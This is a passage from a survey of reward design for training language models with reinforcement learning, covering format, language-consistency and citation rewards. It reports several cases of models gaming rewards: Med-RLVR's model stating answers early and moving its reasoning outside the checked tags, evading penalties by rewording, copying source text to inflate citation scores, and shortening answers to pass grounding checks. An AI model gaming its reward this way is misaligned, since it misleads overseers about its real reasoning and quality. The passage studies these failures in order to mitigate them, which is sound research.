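| Format only | 26.7 | 72.6 | 55.4 | 51.6 |
| Format and length | 33.3 | 76.8 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

For the first 15 steps, the format reward worked as well as the correctness reward, but after that the format-only model barely improved. The combined reward's lead over the correctness reward is less certain than it looks, because the AIME has only 30 questions. When Xin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller training set, the combined reward averaged 55.7 and the correctness reward 52.1. That lead came entirely from four more correct answers on the AIME. The two rewards tied on MATH500, and the correctness reward did better on the AMC.

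Xin and colleagues compare the base model to a student who knows the material but writes poor exam papers. In their tests, the base model solved 94.0% of MATH500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, the same share as after format-only training. The training seems to have made the model more likely to produce a good answer on the first attempt, rather than enabling it to solve more problems.

This helps explain why the two experiments disagree. Xin and colleagues used a much larger model with specialised mathematical training, so it could already produce right answers. They also allowed up to 3,072 tokens, which left room for the working. The two experiments also measured accuracy differently. The smaller one took the last number in the text as the answer, so better tagging alone could not raise the score, whereas it can in a test that requires a properly presented answer.

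### Why format rewards helped Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained different models with the same rewards and data. Their format reward gave 1 to any response containing a boxed expression. After 300 steps, it had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 for a reward based on correct answers and 21.4 for random rewards. But Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the uninformative rewards, and some got worse.

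Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Of those answers, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After 150 steps with the format reward, 93% of its answers contained code. When the researchers withheld the format reward from answers containing Python, the gain disappeared.

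One OLMo model that was bad at this kind of reasoning got worse with the format reward alone but gained 8.9 points with the same combination of rewarding the format and excluding Python. So the effect of a format reward can depend on which of a model's habits happen to become more common along with the format.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute the size of such gains. They compared the untrained models' scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Most of the papers had understated these scores, and in several cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. They argue that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could have produced the same improvement without training. Graphcore Research's review of *Spurious Rewards*, which has the same title, puts the gain from the format reward at about zero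 after this correction, down from the 16.4 points reported in an earlier version.

The objection probably also applies to Xin and colleagues, who recorded a starting score of 50.8 for the same model on the same test, close to the 49.4 that Shao and colleagues recorded. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between rewards, in which rewarding format alone came within 1.4 points of rewarding correctness. If much of the gain came from presentation, that was probably true for both rewards. The Python result is inconclusive because withholding the reward from code also discourages a method the model is good at, and the resulting loss could hide a gain from better presentation.

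Later work has focused on random rewards. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of these rewards to GRPO's cap on changes in token probability, which can favour behaviour the model already prefers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that updates from random rewards mainly change how random the model's outputs are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised answers to test questions that leaked into Qwen's original training data. Under any of these explanations, a gain in test scores would not be good evidence that a format reward had taught the model mathematics.

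### Training without a format reward

If a model can learn the format from the correctness reward, a separate component may be unnecessary. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using only 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They compared it with a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point by its own method:

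| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.5 | 55.0 |

Hu and colleagues needed only a tenth as many training steps, although each step was large, with 64 answers to each of 128 questions. Their result shows that a model can do well without a format reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect because they also used different training data and a different algorithm.

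Training still rewarded the format indirectly, because the verifier checked only the text between the answer tags. The prompt explained the format and supplied the opening reasoning tag. The untrained model already followed the format often, and early training quickly reinforced it.

Removing the format reward made little difference in two experiments with Qwen models that read images or video. In *STVG-R1* (2026), the training curves were nearly identical with and without it, because the model already used the tags. *TPRU* (2026) reports only a marginal drop in performance.

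The format reward matters more when software has to act on every step of the output. *Atlas* (2026) trains a model to pass parts of a problem to other models and tools. Without the format reward, its average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 53.3%, and its score on AMC mathematics problems fell by 12.5 points. The paper attributes this to the model no longer using proper tool syntax or keeping its reasoning and actions in order. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, removing the format reward lowered the average score by only 1.24 points, though some tests got markedly worse and others improved.

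A model's format compliance during training can be a poor guide to its compliance afterwards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that followed the format at least 90% of the time by the end of training on mathematics problems. In later tests, more than half of its outputs were invalid under three of the reward designs, including one that rewarded only correctness. The paper suggests that the cause may be long answers hitting the length limit, or less random sampling of words in the tests than in training.

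### Early answers in medical questions

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They used the same strict scale as Zeng and colleagues, with −1 for a broken format.

The model first ignored the format, then followed it but wrote at great length, then became more concise. Next it started opening its reasoning block with the answer, such as "The correct answer is C", and wrote much less reasoning. Later it wrote its reasoning before the opening tag and left only the conclusion in the block. By the end it had mostly moved the reasoning back inside, but it still used shortcuts in some answers.

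Zhang and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions encourage early answers because they offer so few options. They tried to penalise this, but the model then revealed the answer early in other ways. Penalising wrong answers made early answers more common and slightly reduced accuracy.

Despite these shortcuts, the model did as well on questions from the same exam as a model trained to imitate the right answers, and it scored about 8 percentage points higher on a different set of health questions. But the shortcuts make its reasoning harder to check, because an explanation that comes after the answer may have played no part in choosing it.

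Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added a penalty for each of these behaviours:

R = 1.0 × (answer score) − 0.5 × (early-answer penalty) − 0.3 × (structure penalty)

The early-answer penalty uses a language model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that the reasoning block can be compared with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that score. The structure penalty is a fixed amount that applies when too many words come before the reasoning block. The limits in the published comparison range from 40 to 50 words.

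Tarek and Beheshti trained two small models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from the same exam and 200 from another source. The hacking rate is the share of answers with either fault:

| Model and test | Hacking rate, without → with penalties | Accuracy, without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same exam | 0.23 → 0.05 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Qwen, other source | 0.45 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
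| Llama, same exam | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Llama, other source | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.20 → 0.15 |

The penalties clearly reduced the measured faults in Qwen. Llama improved less on the familiar exam and got worse on both measures on the other questions. With 200 questions per test, the changes in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Most of the improvement probably came from the structure penalty. In a separate breakdown by type of fault, 13% of answers broke the structure without the penalties and 2% did with them. Early answers made up at most 1% even without the penalties, so the more elaborate detector had almost nothing to catch.

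The hacking rate also comes from the same two detectors that set the penalties. A model that learned to reveal the answer in words unlike the stock phrases would count as improved, and this kind of evasion defeated the penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried. The other evidence is weak. Human reviewers preferred the penalised Llama model's answers, but they compared them with the untrained model's answers, not with those of a model trained without the penalties. Two judge models also scored its answers for format, but their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

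## Language-consistency rewards

A language-consistency reward rewards a model for writing in one language, usually that of the question. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), developers use it for two purposes. Some want to stop a model from mixing languages within a chain of thought, a problem seen in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Others want a model to reason in a particular language, such as Japanese, when it would otherwise use English.

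### Why correctness rewards change the language

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether the model reasoned in Korean or in English. But most models are trained on far more English than Korean, and they tend to reason better in it. Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a Korean question. Four reason in Korean and one is right, while four reason in English and three are right. With half the group right, each right rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages sum to +2 for the English rollouts and −2 for the Korean ones, so the update makes English reasoning more likely.

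*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the term "cross-lingual collapse" for a model's switch to another language during training. Its experiments used GRPO and a correctness reward to train three small models on school-level word problems in five languages. On Ukrainian problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters switched abruptly to English between about steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy jumped over the same period. By the end, only 0.3% of its words were Ukrainian, and its accuracy had risen from 53.8% to 70.9%.

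The table shows the percentage of words in the question's language after training:

| Language | OLMo (1 billion parameters) | Qwen (1.5 billion) | Llama (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| Japanese | 2.3 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| Korean | 14.3 | 94.3 | 82.4 |
| Thai | 1.4 | 8.3 | 84.1 |
| Ukrainian | 0.3 | 99.3 | 0.3 |

OLMo, whose original training data was mostly English, abandoned all five languages. According to the paper, collapse is worst in languages with little training data, but the other two models fit that pattern only loosely. Llama abandoned Ukrainian and kept Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. Llama's accuracy on Thai problems rose by 16.3 points, almost as much as on Ukrainian ones, so a model can improve a lot without changing language.

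Harder problems make a language switch more likely, probably because they widen the gap between a model's stronger and weaker languages. After 2,000 steps on Korean word problems, 94.0% of Qwen's words were still Korean. When the training set also included harder mathematics, the share fell to 14.5%.

Switching languages can also help a model that knows both languages well. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025), forcing Chinese-English models to stay in one language lowered accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 5.6 points. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy by forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script. These results are compatible if accuracy depends on access to the languages a model handles best, rather than on mixing itself.

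### Two ways to score language

*DeepSeek-R1* uses a graded reward:

R_language = (words of the chain of thought in the target language) / (all words of the chain of thought)

DeepSeek adds this share directly to the rest of the reward, for reasoning problems and other tasks alike.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes an all-or-nothing check for language consistency. The software removes formulas and code blocks from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, then uses fastText, a small text classifier, to identify the language of each. If all three are in the same language, the rollout earns 0.1, in addition to up to 1.0 for format and correctness.

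Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. Without these translations, a model could always get the bonus by writing only in English. Mistral reports that the finished model follows the user's language with little mixing, including in languages outside this set, and that its reasoning performance did not decline.

Suppose a model writes four rollouts for a French question, each with 40 words of reasoning, and the classifier labels a mixed text by its majority language:

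| Reasoning and answer | DeepSeek's reward | Mistral's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40 French words, French answer | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 30 French and 10 English words, French answer | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 10 French and 30 English words, French answer | 0.25 | 0 |
| 40 French words, English answer | 1.00 | 0 |

DeepSeek's reward is lower if the reasoning contains even a few English words, while Mistral's gives the first two rollouts the same score. But DeepSeek's formula ignores the language of the answer, so the last rollout gets the full language reward. DeepSeek's formula also gives a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in French as much for language as it gives a right answer for correctness, while Mistral's language bonus is smaller than its reward for correctness.

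### What the checks misread

The share of words in the target language depends on which words count as belonging to it. If the ten English words in the second rollout were variable names, a line of code and the name "Dijkstra", the text would be good French but could still score 0.75. Loanwords raise the same problem, since "weekend" is both French and English. Removing formulas first helps only partly. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* removes them but still counts 15% to 20% of words as English in some reasoning that is otherwise in the right language. The causes include headings such as "Step 1", technical terms, and names of algorithms and units.

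That paper identifies languages by their alphabet, which distinguishes Korean from English but would not distinguish French from English. Thai is also difficult to score because it has no spaces between words, so the count depends on how the software divides the text.

Mistral's check avoids many of these errors by removing formulas and code, but a solution made up mostly of formulas then leaves little text to classify, and fastText is unreliable on short texts. In *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a study of answering questions from English sources, nearly every system, including a 70-billion-parameter model, scored about 55% for language consistency on one set of Indonesian questions. The paper attributes these scores to the classifier, which often confuses Indonesian with Malay and labels short answers containing English names as English. The paper's training reward skips the language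 check if either the answer or the reference is shorter than 10 characters.

A model can also exploit a language check that gives a whole text one label. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a training method that combines such a check with a judge model's score for how well the reasoning matches the model's own English reasoning. When the trained model was supposed to reason in Thai, it often used many Chinese and English words. These words probably helped it earn a higher score from the judge, while enough Thai remained for the text to be labeled Thai.

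### What one language costs in accuracy

DeepSeek tested its language reward on a Qwen-based model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people find the output easier to read.

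The cost can be much larger in a language that the model knows less well. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tried several remedies for Llama's switch from Ukrainian to English:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Plus 0.5 × share of Ukrainian words | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Plus 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1 | 85.0 |
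| Discarding rollouts that are at least half English | 63.8 | 88.0 |
| Top-p sampling at 0.8 | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Problems in four languages | 63.5 | 79.6 |

Every remedy largely restored Ukrainian but lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The model scored 53.8% before training, so between half and two-thirds of the accuracy gained in training still remained. The graded and all-or-nothing rewards performed almost identically.

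Two of the remedies change only how the model samples its rollouts. Top-p sampling limits each choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. A lower temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer. Both reduce the chance that the model samples an English solution that training then reinforces. They preserved the target language about as well as the rewards did and reduced accuracy slightly less.

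DeepSeek also found that combining top-p sampling with restricting the update to the tokens available during sampling preserved language consistency when training DeepSeek-V3.2. But the reward for V3.2 also included a language component, so the Ukrainian runs are better evidence that a sampling limit can work alone.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, measured the cost of a bonus like Mistral's in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics problems, with their own method in the last column:

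| Model | Correctness only | With 0.1 language bonus | R3S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.9 | 32.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 48.1 | 36.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.0 | 55.6 | 63.7 |

With the correctness reward alone, almost none of the correct answers came with reasoning in the question's language. With the language-consistency bonus added, nearly all of them did, except for the smallest model in Korean, where none did.

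With a bonus of 0.1, switching to English earns more reward on average if English reasoning is right more than 10 percentage points more often. On the smallest model, the gap in Japanese between the first two columns was about 18 points, yet the model kept to Japanese. A small bonus may be enough as long as the model rarely tries English in its rollouts and so does not learn that English would increase its reward.

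R3S recovers most of the lost accuracy by giving the model more help in the target language. The model translates problems it can already solve in English, then practises them in the target language. If every rollout for a problem fails, R3S shows the model about the first 200 tokens of one of its own correct English solutions and lets it try again. The two larger models ended within a point of the accuracy they reached with the correctness reward. R3S also includes training on English problems, so the hints and translations may not account for all of the recovery.

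Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, found no accuracy cost from the language reward itself. They first trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to imitate worked solutions in six languages, then applied reinforcement learning with or without a language component. These percentages are averages over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian:

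| Stage | Right answer | Reasoning in the requested language | Both, and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2 | 39.8 | 28.6 |
| After imitation | 61.4 | 99.4 | 60.2 |
| Then correctness reward only | 60.5 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| Then correctness and language rewards | 60.1 | 99.8 | 60.0 |

The last two rows have almost the same accuracy, but the model had already lost about 15 points in the imitation stage. Li and colleagues attribute that loss to imitation in general, because imitating only English solutions reduced accuracy in English by about as much as the multilingual training did. Each training run used a single random seed and the test had only 70 problems, so a small drop in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

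Evidence from methods other than reinforcement learning is also mixed. In *LANG* (2026), a prompt raised a small Qwen model's language consistency from 23.3% to 85.1%, but accuracy dropped by 11.3%. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models given existing reasoning in Swahili or Telugu usually did better when it was first translated into English. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that reasoning only in Korean lowered accuracy, though less so on questions about Korean culture. Reasoning mainly in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean usually did best, but a strict language-consistency reward would penalise that mixture.

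### What readers gain

In tests by Li and colleagues, a released Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved 94.3% of problems posed in Swedish at least once in 16 attempts, but never by reasoning in Swedish. A Swedish pupil who wanted to follow the method would need to read English. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference, which is the main argument for accepting some loss of accuracy to keep the reasoning in the language of the question.

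The best language for checking a model's reasoning for errors or misconduct depends on the reviewer. An English-speaking reviewer may find English reasoning about a Ukrainian question easier to check than Ukrainian reasoning. A mixture of English, Chinese and Russian, which Mistral saw in early experiments, is harder to check for almost everyone. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests a compromise in which the model reasons freely and then explains itself briefly in the user's language, but the user then has to trust that the explanation matches the reasoning.

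Language also affects cost, because some languages need more tokens for the same content. With Qwen's tokenizer, Chinese takes almost the same number of tokens as English, but Russian takes 31% more.

A model trained with a language reward may still not reason in the language a user requests. Li and colleagues gave their finished model English problems with an instruction to reason in Spanish, and it complied 1.7% of the time. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) similarly reports English reasoning in about 93% of responses to English questions that specified Spanish. Training on translated problems seems to teach a model to follow the language of the question rather than an instruction about language.

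### Paying for wrong answers in the right language

The language reward that Li and colleagues used had two phases. In the first, they added the components:

R = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × language

A wrong answer written entirely in the requested language therefore earned 0.3. Such answers are much easier to produce than right ones, and wrong answers collected between 44% and 82% of all the reward over most of this phase. In the second phase, a gate removed the payment:

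R = correctness × (0.7 + 0.3 × language)

A right answer still earned up to 1, but a wrong one earned nothing in any language.

The gate stopped those rewards, but its effect on the final model is less clear. The share of problems that the model solved in the requested language at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.4% before the gated phase to 81.7% after it. On a small set of competition problems tracked during training, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.2%. The gated phase also ran for many more steps and used different settings, so this gain may not come from the gate.

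According to *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), the medical model CURE-Med is trained on a weighted sum of correctness (0.65), language (0.30) and format (0.05), with language checked only in the final answer. M-Thinker instead grants the rest of the reward only if the output passes the language check. This prevents a model from gaining reward by switching to English, but, as with other gates, a model that cannot yet write in the target language misses the rest of the reward too.

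### Language against evidence

A language reward can also compete with rewards for using sources. The models in *Distill Where the Student Goes* answer questions in Indonesian, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese from English passages, which tend to make the models answer in English. The reward has three main parts. The first is 1 if the answer is in the same language as the reference answer. The second measures how many of the reference answer's three-character sequences appear in the model's answer. The third is a judge model's score for how correct the answer is and how well the passages support it.

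The developers gave the overlap and judge scores a weight of 1 each and tried 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the language reward. They chose 0.5 because a heavier language reward could dominate early training and reduce the model's use of evidence. Suppose a user wants a Thai answer based on the passages. A fluent Thai answer that ignores them scores 0.1 for overlap and 0.2 from the judge, while an English answer that uses them well scores 0.2 and 0.9. With a language weight of 1, the Thai answer gets the higher total reward, 1.3 to 1.1, but with a weight of 0.5 the English answer does, 1.1 to 0.8. Neither answer is what the user wants, but the lower weight gives the model a stronger incentive to learn to use the passages.

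The language reward had little effect in this system. Removing it lowered average language consistency from 91.92% to 91.66%, and the combined score for language, overlap and judged quality from 77.81 to 77.66. The model was also trained to match the word choices of a larger teacher model, which already kept most answers in the right language. Removing the overlap reward raised language consistency to 94.31%, since reference answers often contain English names, but lowered the combined score by 5 points.

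Without the teacher, the language reward was sometimes too weak. On one set of questions that required combining several passages, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's judge score rose from 74.9 to 84.3 during training, while its language consistency fell from 86.4% to 73.1%. The classifier's trouble with Indonesian probably doesn't explain the fall, because consistency also dropped by 7 to 8 points in Korean and Thai.

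## Citation and evidence rewards

A citation reward scores how an answer refers to its sources and whether those sources support it. Developers use it for models that answer from retrieved documents, including research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric score a weight of 0.5, citation quality 0.2, format 0.2 and search 0.1, so a report that met none of its rubric's criteria could still earn up to 0.5.

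### Four checks on a cited sentence

A well-formed citation may point to a source that the model did not retrieve, a retrieved source may not support the sentence, and a supported sentence may still be false, so format, retrieval, support and truth each need a separate check.

Suppose a search about a museum that opened in 1947 returns ten numbered passages. Passage 3 gives the correct year, passage 5 describes the café, and passage 7 misprints the year as 1974. No other passage mentions the year.

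| Sentence | Well formed | Retrieved | Supported | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1947 [3]. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The museum opened in 1947 [12]. | yes | no | no | yes |
| The museum opened in 1947 [5]. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The museum opened in 1974 [7]. | yes | yes | yes | no |

A simple pattern match can check whether a citation is well formed. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent with 8 billion parameters. Any answer with at least one pair of citation tags receives 0.3 of their format reward, even if the cited source does not exist.

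The software stores each search snippet under an ID, then checks that every ID the answer cites matches a stored snippet. This catches invented sources, but the model can still attach a real ID to an unrelated sentence.

Checking whether a source supports a sentence requires a model that compares the two texts. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, use an entailment model, which predicts whether the cited passages imply the answer's sentence. Shao and colleagues use a judge model that gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Either kind of model can mistake a shared topic for support. In one prompt used for testing, Shao and colleagues even tell the judge to count a source as supporting when only its title is available and the title looks relevant.

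Even a perfect support check would accept the sentence about 1974, so checking whether a claim is true requires evidence from outside the cited source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, split a model's answers into individual claims and retrieve ten Wikipedia documents for each. A verifier model then labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided. Doing this for every rollout would be slow, so they do it once, before training, on answers from the original model. They use the results to train a small model that predicts whether a claim is true without retrieving documents. Its predictions can reproduce errors from Wikipedia, and they may be less accurate for claims unlike those in its training data.

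A sentence can also be true but unsupported by the retrieved passages. In one of Huang and colleagues' datasets, the retrieved passages contained 9.1% of the key facts, but ChatGPT's answers included 13.5%. Some of those facts must have come from the model's memory, so it had no passage to cite for them.

### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that help to support the sentence they are attached to. The F1 of these two figures is low if either of them is low:

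F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first cites one passage, which supports it. The second cites two passages and needs both. The third cites one passage that supports it and one that is irrelevant. The fourth makes a factual claim without a citation. Three of the four sentences have support, so recall is 0.75. Four of the five citations are relevant, so precision is 0.80, and F1 is about 0.77.

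The model could change these figures in several ways. The table assumes that the search returned ten passages, one of which would support the fourth sentence:

| Change to the answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Keep only the first citation | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Cite all ten passages after every sentence | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Delete the fourth sentence | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
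| Replace each sentence with one copied from a passage, and cite it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F1 penalises citing too little or too much, but it rewards leaving things out, and it rewards copying because a passage always supports its own words. Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of a trick for raising citation precision. During training, their system uses a language model to compare rollouts and write new rubric criteria, including negative ones that penalise habits such as copying.

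Their citation reward also differs from the plain F1 above. It calculates an F1 for each claim, averages these, and adds credit for sources that exist:

R = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that exist

The judge reads all the passages cited for a claim together, so the irrelevant citation in the third sentence would probably not lower the reward, because another passage cited there supports the sentence. If all the IDs exist, the average F1 is 0.75 and the reward is 0.85. An answer that attached a real but irrelevant source to every claim would still earn 0.4. An answer without citations would earn 0 if all its claims needed them, but 0.6 if the judge decided that none did. This gives the model some incentive to write bland claims.

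### Rewarding each sentence and citation

Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters using PPO, which allowed them to place rewards at different points in an answer. The model received 0.2 at the end of each sentence that its citations supported and −0.2 otherwise. It also received 0.2 at the closing bracket of each relevant citation and −0.2 at the closing bracket of each irrelevant one. At the end of the answer, it received 0.2 for each key fact it had included and −0.2 for each one it had missed. Placing rewards this way shows which citation was wrong, whereas GRPO would apply one advantage to the whole answer.

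The model first learned to cite by imitating ChatGPT. In the most successful version, it then trained on its own highest-scoring answers before reinforcement learning. On ELI5, a set of mostly why and how questions, citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and precision from 45.7% to 60.2%. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, reinforcement learning alone reached modestly higher precision when the rewards were placed separately (72.4%) than when the model received the total at the end (70.1%).

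The tests used the same scoring functions as the reward, so the model may partly have learned what the entailment model accepts. On questions from an unfamiliar dataset, the share of sentences with supporting citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of true claims barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. The model also wrote 14% fewer sentences.

Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the reward. For this comparison they trained the model only on its own highest-scoring answers, without reinforcement learning. QAMPARI is a set of questions whose answers are lists, and all figures are percentages:

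| Reward | ASQA: key facts | ASQA: citation recall | ASQA: citation precision | QAMPARI: key facts | QAMPARI: citation recall | QAMPARI: citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and citations | 40.2 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 21.7 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 21.5 |

Trained with the correctness reward alone, the model wrote longer answers and included more of the facts, but cited them badly. With the citation reward alone, it lost little on ASQA but left out many items on QAMPARI, probably because each extra item in a list is another chance to make an unsupported claim.

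Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from their best model. In about 63% of the citation errors, the model misread the cited passage, for example by garbling the relationship between two people. Another 32% were irrelevant citations, and in the other 5% the model reported a passage correctly but gave another passage's number. A reader would therefore have to compare the answer carefully with the cited passage to catch most of the remaining errors.

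### Citation rewards for research agents

Shao and colleagues' agent also began by imitating a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then raised its citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and its citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6% on a scientific literature test. The reward also covered rubric criteria, format and searching, so it is unclear from these gains how much the citation component contributed.

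To find out, they split a training run at step 650 and continued it to step 1,300 with and without the citation reward:

| Test | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| Research questions | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| Scientific literature | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| General research reports | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

Removing the citation reward did no visible harm. Citation precision and recall make up half of the scientific literature score, so they cannot have fallen much unless better content offset the drop. But both versions had already trained with the reward for 650 steps. The experiment shows that the agent kept the citation behavior it had learned, but not whether it would have learned that behavior from the rubric alone. Shao and colleagues also used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps of their main run.

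Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, build citations into a check of the agent's whole argument. Consider the question "Which river runs through the birthplace of the architect who designed the city museum?" A language model breaks it into three statements, about who designed the museum, where that person was born and which river runs through the town. A judge model then applies three steps to the agent's final response:

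1. The response must name the architect, the town and the river.
2. The pages it cites must support each statement with those names filled in.
3. Each supported statement must connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

The last step stops the agent from earning credit for well-sourced facts about an architect who has nothing to do with its answer. The reward is gated on correctness:

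R = correctness × (0.7 + 0.3 × C)

where C is the share of statements that pass all three steps, divided by the highest share in the group.

The software pools all the cited pages before the judge looks for support, and the formula has no precision term. An agent could therefore increase its reward by citing every page it found. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages.

They tested variants of the reward on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. These are average accuracies over four tests that require long web searches:

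| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 |
| Correctness reward only | 28.7 |
| Evidence weight 0.1 | 30.8 |
| Evidence weight 0.3 | 36.6 |
| Evidence weight 0.5 | 32.4 |
| Weight 0.3, without the naming step | 34.3 |
| Weight 0.3, without the connection step | 31.9 |
| Weight 0.3, with evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Restricting the evidence reward to correct answers matters most. When wrong answers could also earn it, the model did worse than with no evidence reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that many groups contain few correct answers early in training, so wrong answers with good citations get positive advantages.

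None of these variants removes only the citation check, so its separate effect is unknown. The poor result for the correctness reward also depends on the test conditions, which let the model use twice as much text as in training. At the training limit, the correctness reward improved on imitation, from 22.8% to 27.8% on average, though the full method reached 32.8%.

Rewarding only correctness can reduce the evidence a model gives, even when its answers are right. On questions that all versions of a larger model solved, the model cited 3.8 pages per answer before reinforcement learning and 3.5 after training on correctness alone. The number of supported statements, out of about 10, fell from 6.2 to 5.3. The version trained with the evidence reward cited 4.3 pages and supported 6.6 statements.

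These counts depend on a judge model. Human reviewers agreed with 95.1% of its verdicts on 164 statements, but the statements came from only ten searches, all by a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The review therefore cannot show whether the judge stayed accurate once the agent had trained against it.

### Grounding against coverage

An answer is grounded if the provided documents support its claims or, when there are no documents, if reliable general knowledge does. A model can most simply avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims.

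Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Refuse to Richness*. Their grounding reward, G, is 1 if an answer contains no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a 20-sentence answer earns the reward about 36% of the time and a 5-sentence answer about 77% of the time. The model can therefore more than double its average reward by writing shorter answers, without becoming more accurate.

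The coverage reward, C, scores each answer against a rubric of required and optional points written for that question. An answer earns up to 0.8 in proportion to the required points it covers. Once it has covered all of them, optional points can add at most another 0.2. Two language models write the rubrics independently, and a third merges them.

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and a DeepSeek-distilled Llama model with 8 billion on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with documents. In early runs with only the grounding reward, the Llama model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps. They responded with a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The results below come from training with that safeguard in place. "Preference" is a judge's verdict on whether the answer beats one from the original model:

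| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: factual sentences | Llama: grounding | Llama: coverage | Llama: factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
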